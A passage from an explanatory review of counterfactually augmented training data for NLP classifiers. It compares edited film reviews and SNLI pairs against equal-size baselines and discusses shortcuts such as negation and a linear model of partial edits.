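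The scores on edited test reviews are more direct evidence of what the classifiers were using. After training with noise in the edited words, BERT scored 69.0% on original reviews and 31.8% on edited ones. Because the edits flip the labels, it would have scored 31.0% on edited reviews if it had ignored the edits. The linear classifier scored 17.1% on edited reviews. When the noise was in the unedited words instead, BERT scored 81.0% on edited reviews and the linear classifier scored 74.3%.

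Kaushik and colleagues ran the same test on a set of film reviews from 2007, in which annotators had highlighted the passages that supported the label but had not rewritten anything. Longformer, a language model built for long texts, lost 26.4 points on Yelp when they replaced the highlighted words and 3.9 when they replaced the others. (The paper describes the second change as a gain, but its table shows a loss.) The linear classifier's losses of 16.9 and 14.6 points fit the prediction poorly.

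### The same test on sentence pairs

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues used SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that explain the label. They kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, so that they could add noise gradually. No neutral pairs qualified, so the model had to choose only between entailment and contradiction, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. In most of these pairs the highlighted words outnumber the others, so replacing all the highlighted words corrupts more of the text than replacing all the others. The paper's appendix therefore adds a smaller sample in which the two counts are within 30% of each other. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SNLI and on one of MNLI's two development sets. Results on the other set were similar.

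| Training pairs | Test data | No noise | Highlighted words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more highlighted words | SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| Ten or more highlighted words | MNLI | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |
| Similar numbers of both | SNLI | 90.0 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Similar numbers of both | MNLI | 74.1 | 54.6 | 61.9 |

In the first sample, replacing the highlighted words lowered the MNLI score by 22.3 points, while replacing the other words lowered it by only 4.8. When similar numbers of words were replaced, the drops were 19.5 and 12.2 points, so much of the original gap came from the number of words replaced. Removing the supposedly spurious words never produced a clear gain outside the training domain. The NLI results support the claim that people highlight the important words, but give little evidence that the other words do harm.

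### Words picked by a program

A program could also choose the important words, which would be much cheaper than paying editors. Kaushik and colleagues tried two common methods. One uses attention, the weights a neural network assigns to words as it processes a text. The other uses saliency, which measures how strongly a small change in a word's internal representation affects the prediction.

The results did not consistently follow the predicted pattern. With words chosen by attention, the linear classifier scored 75.9% on Yelp after noise in the chosen words and 74.4% after noise in the rest, so it made little difference which words received the noise. With words chosen by saliency, BERT scored 82.7% on Yelp after noise in the chosen words but only 53.1% after noise in the rest, the opposite of what the theory predicts for causes. The linear classifier's saliency results, 72.2% and 78.6%,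 did differ in the predicted direction. Both methods choose words using a classifier that has itself learned from spurious features, so they may well select some of those features.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, later had more success with a saliency method on NLI. They used only examples that their classifier had labelled correctly, assuming it was more likely to have relied on the right words in those. The chosen words matched human highlighting moderately well, scoring 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the noise test by masking words, they found the predicted pattern. So people may not be needed to find the words that matter. Kaushik and colleagues also had programs rewrite whole reviews, but classifiers trained on the human edits did better.

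### What the argument assumes

The result of 1/2 and 0 requires the edit to change every robust feature, because least squares treats a robust feature that editors leave unchanged the same way as a spurious one.

The edit must also move the robust feature all the way to the new label's side. Suppose editors only make a review lukewarm, which moves the robust feature to zero. In the simple model, the weights then become 4/11 on the robust feature and −1/11 on the spurious one, so the classifier counts the spurious feature in the wrong direction. This happens because most lukewarm reviews in the training set are edited ones, in which the spurious feature still matches the old label.

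The edit must also leave everything else unchanged. BERT could often detect traces of editing, and a flexible classifier could use such traces to keep relying on "horror", with one rule for original texts and another for edited ones. Editors may also have to guess at context that the text does not mention. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that if they always assume the most likely context, a model trained on their edits may still depend on spurious features. It recommends giving editors suggestions that cover all the likely contexts.

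Real edits meet these conditions only roughly. Gardner and colleagues proved a related theorem about when edited copies are free of correlations between single words and labels. They had to assume that features, the edits to them and the resulting label changes are all independent of one another. They say that no human edits to language can realistically satisfy this assumption, and they use the theorem as a guide for monitoring a dataset while people edit it.

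Even a perfect edit may not raise accuracy on a new dataset. Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews might still hold for audiobooks. A classifier that has stopped using genre would then lose accuracy on audiobook reviews, as the edited model does in the first row of the accuracy table.

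## Out-of-domain tests against equal amounts of ordinary data

Much of the apparent benefit of edited copies can come from having more data. In results that Kaushik and colleagues published in 2020, BERT scored 76.2% on Amazon product reviews after training on 1,707 original film reviews, 80.0% after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews, and 83.3% after training on the originals and their edited copies. Doubling the number of reviews therefore accounts for 3.8 of the 7.1 points gained with edited copies. For the linear classifier, it accounts for only 1.3 of 6.1 points.

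An equal-size baseline is a demanding test because each edited copy replaces a new review, which would have covered another film in another writer's words. The augmented set does better only if the contrast between each original and its edited copy helps more than the added variety would have.

### Two sets of results for film reviews

The first results favoured the edits. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on the 3,414 original and edited reviews, and again on 3,400 ordinary ones. They tested them on tweets, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of goods such as appliances, software and gift cards. Training on the augmented set instead of the ordinary reviews raised BERT's score from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Training on the augmented set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was a classifier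 built on ELMo, an earlier pretrained language model, which scored 78.4% on Amazon with the augmented set and 79.1% with ordinary reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison for their 2020 paper. The augmented set did better every time, but by quite different margins. The table shows its lead over the equal-size baseline, in percentage points, for the four kinds of classifier that appear in both papers. The LSTM is a neural network that processes text word by word and, unlike BERT, is not pretrained.

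| Classifier | Amazon, 2019 | Amazon, 2020 | Tweets, 2019 | Tweets, 2020 | Yelp, 2019 | Yelp, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| LSTM | 16.8 | 2.5 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Ten of the twelve leads shrank, and the average lead fell from 8.5 points to 4.7. Naive Bayes lost most of its lead on Amazon, while BERT's lead on tweets nearly tripled.

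The 2019 test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. Kaushik and colleagues balanced them in 2020, and this change affects every row. On an unbalanced set, accuracy depends partly on which label a classifier tends to favour. Suppose 80% of the test reviews are positive. A classifier that gets 90% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones right will score 84%, and one with those two rates swapped will score 66%. On a balanced set, both will score 75%.

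Naive Bayes seems to be an example of this. Between the two papers, its Amazon score rose from 66.9% to 74.3% after ordinary training and fell from 82.6% to 78.6% after augmented training. If only the balance of labels changed, the classifier was better at recognising the rarer label after ordinary training and the more common one after augmented training, so the unbalanced test would have exaggerated the difference.

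The same effect could have hidden part of the lead that augmented training gave BERT on tweets. When the tweets were balanced, BERT's score after augmented training barely changed (82.9% to 82.8%), but its score after ordinary training fell from 79.3% to 72.6%, as it would if ordinary training had made BERT favour the label that most of the unbalanced tweets had. The resulting lead of 10.2 points is probably too high, though. BERT had scored 76.4% on the balanced tweets after training on only 1,707 originals, and doubling the amount of ordinary data should not lower the score by almost four points, so the 72.6% may be partly bad luck.

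The LSTM also changed. The 2020 version was larger, represented each word with 300 numbers instead of 50, and combined the words differently. Augmented training's lead on Amazon shrank mainly because the LSTM's score after that training fell from 82.7% to 71.4%, so the new network may have been less suited to a small training set.

### Stronger baselines for the same reviews

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with the same human edits, equal numbers of training examples and ten training runs per set-up. It added SST-2, a test set of short passages from film reviews. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

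| Test data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, augmented | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (in-domain) | 90.2 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 90.1 |
| Amazon | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| Tweets | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| SST-2 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Yelp | 91.0 | 89.9 | 94.0 | 92.2 |

Averaged over the four out-of-domain sets, the edits raised BERT's score by 0.9 points and RoBERTa's by 0.5, but they lowered both models' scores on Yelp. A third model, a version of BERT designed for comparing sentences, also lost on Yelp (by 1.9 points) and gained on the other three sets. Each model's loss on Yelp is more than 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

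Kaushik and colleagues had found the opposite for BERT on Yelp, where augmented training led by 4.1 and 2.3 points. The results differ mainly in the baseline. After ordinary training, BERT scored about 85% on Yelp in their experiments and 91.0% in those of Qiu and colleagues. After augmented training, the scores were much closer, at 89.4% and 86.6% in the older papers and 89.9% in the newer one. Qiu and colleagues tried six learning rates and kept the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out data. This better training may have helped models trained on ordinary reviews more than those trained on augmented data, but this is a guess, since the samples of Yelp reviews may also differ.

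Adding altered copies that keep their original labels can also raise accuracy well above that from training on the original examples alone. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa-large separately on the original film reviews, on the originals with their human edits, and on the originals with one randomly altered copy of each. The random alterations replace words with synonyms, or insert, delete or swap words, and leave the label unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

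| Test data | Originals only | With random copies | With human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| Tweets | 73.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| Food reviews | 95.2 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Yelp | 94.9 | 95.3 | 92.2 |

Compared with the originals alone, the human edits seem to add 9.2 points on SST-2 and 7.6 on tweets. The random copies add slightly more, without the losses that the human edits cause on food reviews and Yelp. So this model needed more training examples to handle short texts, but their labels did not have to differ from those of the originals. A researcher who had tested only the human edits would probably have attributed the gains to the contrast between the originals and their edits.

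Ordinary training may not get the full benefit of the edits, though. Qiu and colleagues' method places each original in the same training batch as its edited copy and adds a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls the model's internal representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those of differently labelled texts apart. The method raised BERT's average on the four out-of-domain sets to 87.7%, 2.2 points above ordinary training on ordinary reviews. Part of that gain comes from the contrastive loss itself, since the better of two other contrastive methods, trained on the same amount of data without the human edits, reached 86.4%. That leaves 1.2 points for the edits and the pairing. The corresponding gain for RoBERTa is only 0.4 points.

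### Sentence pairs

In their first paper, Kaushik and colleagues tested NLI classifiers only on original and edited SNLI pairs. Huang and colleagues tested such classifiers outside the training domain, comparing the augmented training set with its seed pairs alone and with an equal number of ordinary pairs. They trained RoBERTa in rounds of 20 runs with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. They drew five different samples of ordinary pairs so the result would not depend on a single sample.

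On MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs, the median run with augmented data beat the median run with the seeds but did no better than the median run with ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues note that Khashabi and colleagues had already found much the same for yes/no questions about a passage, where adding edited questions gave out-of-domain results similar to or worse than those from adding ordinary questions.

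Huang and colleagues suspected that the improvement over the seeds came from more varied wording, so they counted the distinct word sequences in each training set.

| Length of sequence | Seeds (1,700) | Augmented (8,300) | Ordinary (8,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

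Adding the edits to the seeds roughly doubles the number of four-word sequences, but the ordinary set has nearly three times as many as the seeds. Each edited copy adds about three new sequences on average, compared with nearly six for each additional ordinary pair, because editors were told to change as little as possible.

The augmented set did as well as the ordinary one despite having less variety, which suggests that the contrasts help, perhaps about as much as the variety they displace. The counts can't establish this, because new sequences may help less and less as a training set grows.

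### Negation and word overlap

Huang and colleagues also used two collections of diagnostic examples that test for particular weaknesses. One has categories for antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, length mismatch and spelling errors. The other covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and background knowledge. In most categories, models trained on the augmented set and on the ordinary set of equal size performed similarly.

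The negation examples were the exception. They are MNLI pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. The phrase does not change the correct label, but it contains a negation, which often accompanies contradictions in SNLI. RoBERTa did worse on these examples after augmented training than after training on ordinary pairs or on the seeds alone. The edits therefore made the classifier less robust to irrelevant negation, even though they almost quintupled its training data.

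Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This is plausible because "no" is among the ten words that editors most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, according to Kaushik and colleagues' list. Edited copies cancel the weight of words that editors leave alone, such as "horror" in film reviews, but not the weight of words that editors insert to produce a particular label.

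Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness four years later, using seven training runs per setup. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Matched" pairs come from the same kinds of text as MNLI's training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds.

| Test data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, augmented | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 78.9 | 73.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
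| MNLI, matched | 57.4 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 59.4 | 60.8 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Spelling errors | 53.6 | 54.0 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Word overlap | 50.8 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Negation | 41.0 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 45.8 |

On MNLI, the two kinds of training give scores within 1.5 points of each other, as expected from Huang and colleagues' results. On negation, training on the augmented set instead of ordinary data lowered BERT's score by 5.5 points, RoBERTa's by 6.7 and the sentence-comparison model's by 10.2.

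The edits seem to have made the models rely less on word overlap. Classifiers tend to predict that a hypothesis follows from its premise when the two share many words. An editor who changes one or two words leaves most of the shared words in place, so pairs with similar overlap have all three labels, and overlap predicts the label less well. All three models improved on the word-overlap examples, by 3.0 to 6.6 points. The evidence is weaker than for negation, because the word-overlap scores varied more between runs and Huang and colleagues reported no such gain. If both effects are real, the same edits that reduced reliance on word overlap increased reliance on negation.

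Contrastive training helped more here than with film reviews. BERT scored about three points higher on average across the five out-of-domain sets with Qiu and colleagues' method than with the best contrastive method that did not use the human edits. For RoBERTa, the difference was less than one point.

### Sexism and hate speech

The most favourable equal-size results since the first papers come from *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, by Sen, Samory and colleagues. They studied sentiment, sexism and hate speech, and kept each training set the same size by replacing ordinary examples with edited ones. They replaced half of the examples for sentiment and hate speech, but a quarter for sexism, because editors had turned sexist statements into harmless ones but never the reverse. In one such edit, a claim that "females" should not commentate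 on sport became the same claim about AI.

The tests measured performance with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label, on a scale from 0 to 1. A label's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the examples with that label and is usually right when it assigns the label. The out-of-domain data were tweets for sentiment and separately collected datasets for sexism and hate speech.

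| Task | Test data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, with edits | Logistic regression, ordinary | Logistic regression, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | In-domain | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | Out-of-domain | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism | In-domain | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Sexism | Out-of-domain | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech | In-domain | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
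| Hate speech | Out-of-domain | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Every out-of-domain score rose and every in-domain score fell. BERT gained only 0.02 for sentiment and 0.03 for hate speech, but its gain for sexism was large. That gain came mostly from the sexist examples, for which BERT's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.62.

Bae and colleagues' results give the sexism finding some support. On a separate set of statements about the workplace, RoBERTa-large scored 81.0% after training on originals alone and 83.1% with human edits. Three methods of making copies that keep the original labels gave between 78.8% and 81.6%. Human edits beat label-preserving copies on this task, which they did not do on film reviews, but the margin is much smaller than with BERT.

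Sen and colleagues also altered the in-domain test examples automatically, without changing their labels. They concluded that training with edits neither helped nor hurt on such examples. Their hate speech figures look less reassuring, because replacing words with synonyms lowered BERT's score from 0.93 to 0.85 when it had been trained with edits, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it had been trained on ordinary data.

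### Which edits helped most

To find out which edits were responsible for the gains, Sen and colleagues sorted them with word lists. Direct edits target what the classifier is supposed to detect by changing emotional words for sentiment, gender words for sexism, or words for social groups for hate speech. General edits use devices such as adding a negation or a hedge. The automatic sorting was right for 89 of the 100 pairs checked. The researchers then trained BERT with only direct edits, only general edits, or equal numbers of both, with edits making up 10% to 20% of the training set.

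The direct edits worked best for sexism, especially at the higher share, but the mixture did better for hate speech. Only 23% of the hate-speech edits changed a word for a social group, whereas 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word, so a mixture may be closer to the many ways people can make a hateful message harmless. Sen and colleagues could not run the comparison for sentiment because 98% of the sentiment edits changed emotional words.

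Gender edits succeeded, but if editors usually make a statement harmless by removing the word "women", a classifier may learn that mentioning women is itself a sign of sexism. A higher score on another dataset does not rule this out. Sen and colleagues warn that relying on words for social groups can make a classifier flag people who are reporting abuse they have suffered.

Another experiment varied the share of edited examples in the training data for logistic regression. In-domain scores fell steadily as the share grew. Out-of-domain scores rose at first and then declined, possibly because the classifier began to learn cues peculiar to edited text. The turning point differed between tasks, but equal numbers of edited and ordinary examples worked best overall.

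### Tests since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a current large language model on the human edits and compared it with the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. The closest is Bae and colleagues' work, which used RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019.

Research has largely moved on to edits written by language models, as *COFFEQA* (2026) describes, and recent experiments often lack an equal-size baseline. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 originals and their machine-written copies with BERT trained on the same 500 originals alone. *Macro* (2026) reports experiments with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two multilingual datasets. Copies from the paper's own method raised accuracy on both, while copies from a simpler method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. The baseline was again the originals alone, and the test data came from the same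 source as the training data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses the human-edited SNLI pairs, but only to test models.

The older results are a poor guide to how a current model would do, because the gains from the edits did not consistently shrink with better pretraining. Logistic regression gained more than BERT for sentiment and hate speech, but BERT gained twice as much as logistic regression for sexism.

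### What separates the gains from the failures

Edits tend to help where ordinary training transfers badly. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, all three models did worse with edits on Yelp, where they scored about 90% or more with ordinary training. Almost every gain came on test sets where ordinary training gave between 80% and 87%. Bae and colleagues' human edits lowered accuracy on the two test sets where training on the originals alone gave about 95%, and raised it on the two where that gave less than 80%. In Sen and colleagues' tests, the sexism dataset showed a large gain and was also the one where BERT scored lowest without edits.

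Some of this is unavoidable, since a classifier that scores 95% has little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why the edits cause losses. The linear model of a complete edit explains them, because in that model the edit lowers accuracy wherever the spurious feature still predicts the label. Yelp reviews resemble IMDb reviews in purpose and style, so some of the incidental cues in film reviews probably still predict the label on Yelp. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that Yelp is too close to the training data for the edits to help.

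Poor transfer after ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the edits will help much. BERT then gets only 57.4% of MNLI's matched pairs right, and the edits add about one point. It probably also matters whether the words that editors change decide the label in the new domain. "Awful" marks a negative review of a restaurant as reliably as one of a film, and gender words matter to sexist remarks almost anywhere. But an edit that changes "eating" to "drinking" in a photo caption is of little use for labelling pairs from a government report or a telephone call, where the label may depend on what someone believes or is obliged to do.

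The make-up of the training sets may also affect the results. Edits make up half of the augmented film reviews but four-fifths of the augmented sentence pairs, well above the share that worked best for Sen and colleagues. The NLI set also includes four edits of each seed pair. A set with more seeds and fewer edits of each would lose less variety and might do better against ordinary data.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the disappointing out-of-domain results to language models learning the robust features that editors changed and ignoring the robust features that editors left unchanged.

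## What goes wrong when edits are narrow

When an editor makes the hypothesis about two children false by changing "eating" to "drinking", the word "two" stays and so appears once with each label, as "horror" does in the edited film reviews. Unlike "horror", "two" is relevant to the label, because a hypothesis about three children would also be false. A classifier has to use the number to recognise that. Joshi and He use this example to argue that editing one robust feature can teach a classifier to ignore the others.

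### The linear model with a partial edit

We can make the argument exact with their linear model. We split the robust features into a part x₁ that editors change and a part x₂ that they leave alone, with means yμ₁ and yμ₂. Let a be the squared length of μ₁. As before, the combined vector (μ₁, μ₂) has length 1, so the squared length of μ₂ is 1 − a. Roughly, a is the share of the robust evidence that editors change, and it is 1 for a complete edit.

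In the originals, x₂ times the label averages μ₂. In the edited copies it averages −μ₂, because the label has changed sign but x₂ has not. With equal numbers of originals and copies, the two averages cancel. The average product of x₂ and x₁ cancels too. The same holds for the spurious features xₛ, so least squares gives both x₂ and xₛ a weight of 0. The weight on x₁ is μ₁/(1 + a).

Joshi and He measure the damage on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Their error is the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the score of the ideal classifier, which has weights μᵣ/2 and 0. Ordinary training gives an error of 1/6. After a partial edit the error is

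(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The table also gives the share of correct answers, worked out from the same weights.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.167 | 76% |
| With edits, a = 0.3 | 0.269 | 71% |
| With edits, a = 0.5 | 0.167 | 76% |
| With edits, a = 0.8 | 0.056 | 81% |
| With complete edits, a = 1 | 0 | 84% |

Edits that change less than half of the robust evidence are therefore worse than no edits, because the classifier stops using the spurious feature but loses more useful evidence than misleading evidence.

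### Where the break-even point lies

Joshi and He put the break-even point at (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, instead of 0.5. The difference comes from one term in the proof in their Appendix A.

The squared difference between the two scores expands into three averages. The square of the ideal score averages 1/2, and the square of the other classifier's score averages a/(1 + a). The third term, which the proof subtracts, comes from the product of the two scores and depends on the average of x₂x₁ᵀ, the products of unedited and edited robust features. The proof sets this average to zero, but it is μ₂μ₁ᵀ. The model assumes that x₁ and x₂ are independent given the label, but both depend on the label, so they are correlated across all examples. The same appendix gives the average of xᵣxᵣᵀ as I + μᵣμᵣᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and this expression contains μ₂μ₁ᵀ as one of its blocks.

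If the block is left out, the third term is a and the error is 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a. Restoring the block makes the third term 2a/(1 + a), which gives the formula above. The qualitative claim still holds, since narrow edits can do worse than none, but edits don't have to be as wide as the paper suggests before they help.

A second derivation also gives 0.5. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem "myopia" and study it with Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates two groups by comparing the distance between their means with the spread inside each group. They measure the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the ideal one. When robust and spurious features are equally strong, the cosine is √a after training on partial edits and 1/√2 after ordinary training,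 which are equal at a = 0.5.

The formula also covers features of unequal strength. If the squared strength of the spurious features is S times that of the robust ones, the break-even point is 1/(1 + S). To break even, edits have to change a third of the robust evidence when S is 2 and two-thirds when S is 1/2, because there is less to gain from removing spurious features when they are weak.

The figures so far assume that the spurious feature is useless in the new setting. If the features are equally strong in training and the spurious one keeps a fifth of its strength at test time, accuracy is the same with and without the edits at a = 0.72. If the spurious feature keeps more than about 41% of its strength, even a complete edit lowers accuracy, as may have happened on Yelp.

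Fan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why edits help more with sentiment than with NLI. Relatively few features decide a review's label, so an editor is likely to change most of them. A sentence pair has many such features. For example, an editor can make a hypothesis false by changing who is acting, what they are doing, where, or how many there are, but usually changes only one of these.

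### Training on one edit type at a time

Joshi and He tested the prediction by using linguistic rules to sort edits into six types: replacing single words ("swimming" with "running"), inserting words (a "tall" man), deleting words, replacing short phrases ("saw" with "had just met"), changing number words, and adding or removing negations. For each of the three types with enough training examples, they trained RoBERTa on 700 seed pairs and 700 copies with only that type of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set contains edited pairs of one type and their seeds. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

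| Training edits | Words replaced | Insertions | Phrases replaced | Numbers | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by 7.4 points on word replacements and by 14.3 points on negations. Inserting a detail such as "tall" often makes an entailed hypothesis neutral, so the classifier may have learned to look for extra detail. That would also explain why it improved on deletions, which are insertions in reverse.

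Phrase replacement is the exception. Training on it beat training on ordinary pairs when tested on word replacements, insertions and deletions, but not on numbers or negations. Joshi and He point out that the category is broad, because a phrase can be any constituent of a sentence and replacing one can amount to replacing a word. This fits the theory, since the widest edit type transferred best. Oddly, training on phrase replacements did slightly worse than training on ordinary pairs on phrase replacements.

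All these figures come from a single sample of training data. In the appendix, Joshi and He repeated the comparison with five samples, and the results for word replacement changed. Averaged over the samples, word replacement beat ordinary pairs on all six test sets, by 1.1 to 6.8 points, and so did phrase replacement. Only insertions still did harm, with losses of 4.0 points on word replacements, 2.1 on phrases, 1.0 on numbers and 9.0 on negations. The negation test set has only 80 examples, so 9 points is about seven of them. The evidence that a narrow edit can damage other abilities is fairly good for insertions and weak for word and phrase replacement.

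Fan and colleagues found a possible case in sentiment analysis, where RoBERTa trained with edits tended to make mistakes on short film reviews with complicated structure. One review begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on unedited reviews gave the positive label a probability of 0.99, but the model trained with edits rated negative as slightly more likely. Editors who change as little as possible mostly swap words and leave the "but" where it is, so sentence structure may be a robust feature that the edits hide. Fan and colleagues chose five such sentences to illustrate the pattern and did not measure how much of the error it explains.

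### Small doses of narrow edits

Joshi and He ran a similar experiment on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages. Edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training questions, because training on edited pairs alone had done no better than guessing. Here, training on word or phrase replacements raised accuracy on every other edit type, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on word replacements and 2.2 on phrase replacements, but raised it on number edits and insertions. Some of the gains may come from training on edited questions of any kind, since the baseline was trained on none.

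The edits probably did so little harm because they were a small share of the data. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 NLI pairs, of which 10% were edits of one type, the largest loss on any test set was 1.5 points. Insertions had lowered the score on negations by 14.3 points when they made up half the data, but at 10% they did not lower it.

The linear model gives the same result. With a = 0.3 and one edited copy for every nine originals, the unedited features no longer cancel, because the originals outnumber the copies. Their weight falls to about half that of the edited part instead of to zero. On data where the spurious feature is useless, accuracy is 78%, compared with 76% for ordinary training and 71% for a half-and-half mixture. A few narrow edits therefore reduce reliance on spurious features without eliminating the weight on robust features that editors left alone.

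That doesn't show which share is best for real data. Equal numbers worked best for Sen and colleagues, but most of their sentiment and sexism edits changed the words that decide the label, which corresponds to a high value of a.

### Larger training sets and better models

If edits keep changing the same few features, collecting more of them should help less and less. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on NLI sets of increasing size and tested it on MNLI. Augmented data did better than an equal number of ordinary pairs below about 2,000 examples, but worse above that. With BoolQ, tested on another reading dataset, MultiRC, the two kinds of data scored about the same at roughly 1,000 examples, and adding more edited data lowered the score. Joshi and He suspect that the classifier overfitted to the types of edit in the BoolQ set.

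Their explanation is that each new ordinary pair can add a robust feature missing from the training set, while another edit usually repeats a type already there. Likewise, in the linear model, a depends on what editors change, not on how many copies they make. An experiment with a few hundred edits can therefore overstate how much several thousand would help.

Better pretraining seems to have a similar effect. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on the edited pairs and 59.7% after training on ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%, respectively. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from ordinary data most of what it would learn from the edits. However, BERT's half-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and RoBERTa's drop is larger than in other work. Huang and colleagues found no difference for RoBERTa on MNLI, and Qiu and colleagues found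 none on the matched half.

Results from a larger model, RoBERTa-large, fit this pattern. Bae and colleagues tested it on two hard subsets of MNLI. It scored 73.3% and 74.0% when trained on the original SNLI pairs alone. Adding the human edits lowered these scores to 71.7% and 71.5%, even though it made the training set five times as large. On NLI, the human edits appear to help less and then hurt as pretraining improves, although the experiments differ in too many ways to show a smooth trend.

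### Shortcuts that the edits add

Narrow edits can also create cues. Negation words were already a sign of contradiction in SNLI. Joshi and He found that, among pairs whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't", the share of contradictions was even larger in the seeds and edited copies together than in the seeds alone.

They then tested two sets of counter-examples, in which the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on the artificial examples that had exposed the same weakness in Huang and colleagues' tests, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on natural pairs from MNLI. The drop on natural pairs is more important because it shows that the problem is not limited to odd phrases such as "and false is not true".

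Word overlap followed the same pattern in the training data. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise, entailments were a larger share after editing than before. One likely reason is that an editor can make a hypothesis true by borrowing words from the premise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that edits weaken the link between overlap and entailment, so the better word-overlap scores that Qiu and colleagues measured may have another cause. Joshi and He also tested overlap on a dataset called HANS, but the results could not settle the question because models scored below 10% on its non-entailed pairs with or without edited training data.

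Even when each edit is sound, the edits together can create a shortcut for a classifier. An editor who wants to change a text's meaning can only change its words, and the classifier has only those words to learn from.

One remedy is to edit the premise and leave the hypothesis unchanged. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that give away the label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. A language model then rewrote the premise to change the label, and two models had to agree that each edit was valid. In the resulting set of test pairs, exactly half of those containing "nobody is" are contradictions.

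ELECTRA, a small language model already trained on SNLI, labelled both members of a test pair correctly in 63.5% of cases before further training on such pairs and 81.0% afterwards. Training on the pairs alone lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, redrawn in each pass through the data, limited the loss to 1.0 point and kept the whole gain. But Román Jaimes made the test pairs with the same procedure as the training pairs and did not test outside SNLI. The method clearly neutralises a shortcut in the hypothesis, though it could add new ones to the premise, where the editing model inserted words such as "alone" and "inside" to create contradictions.

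### Wider edits

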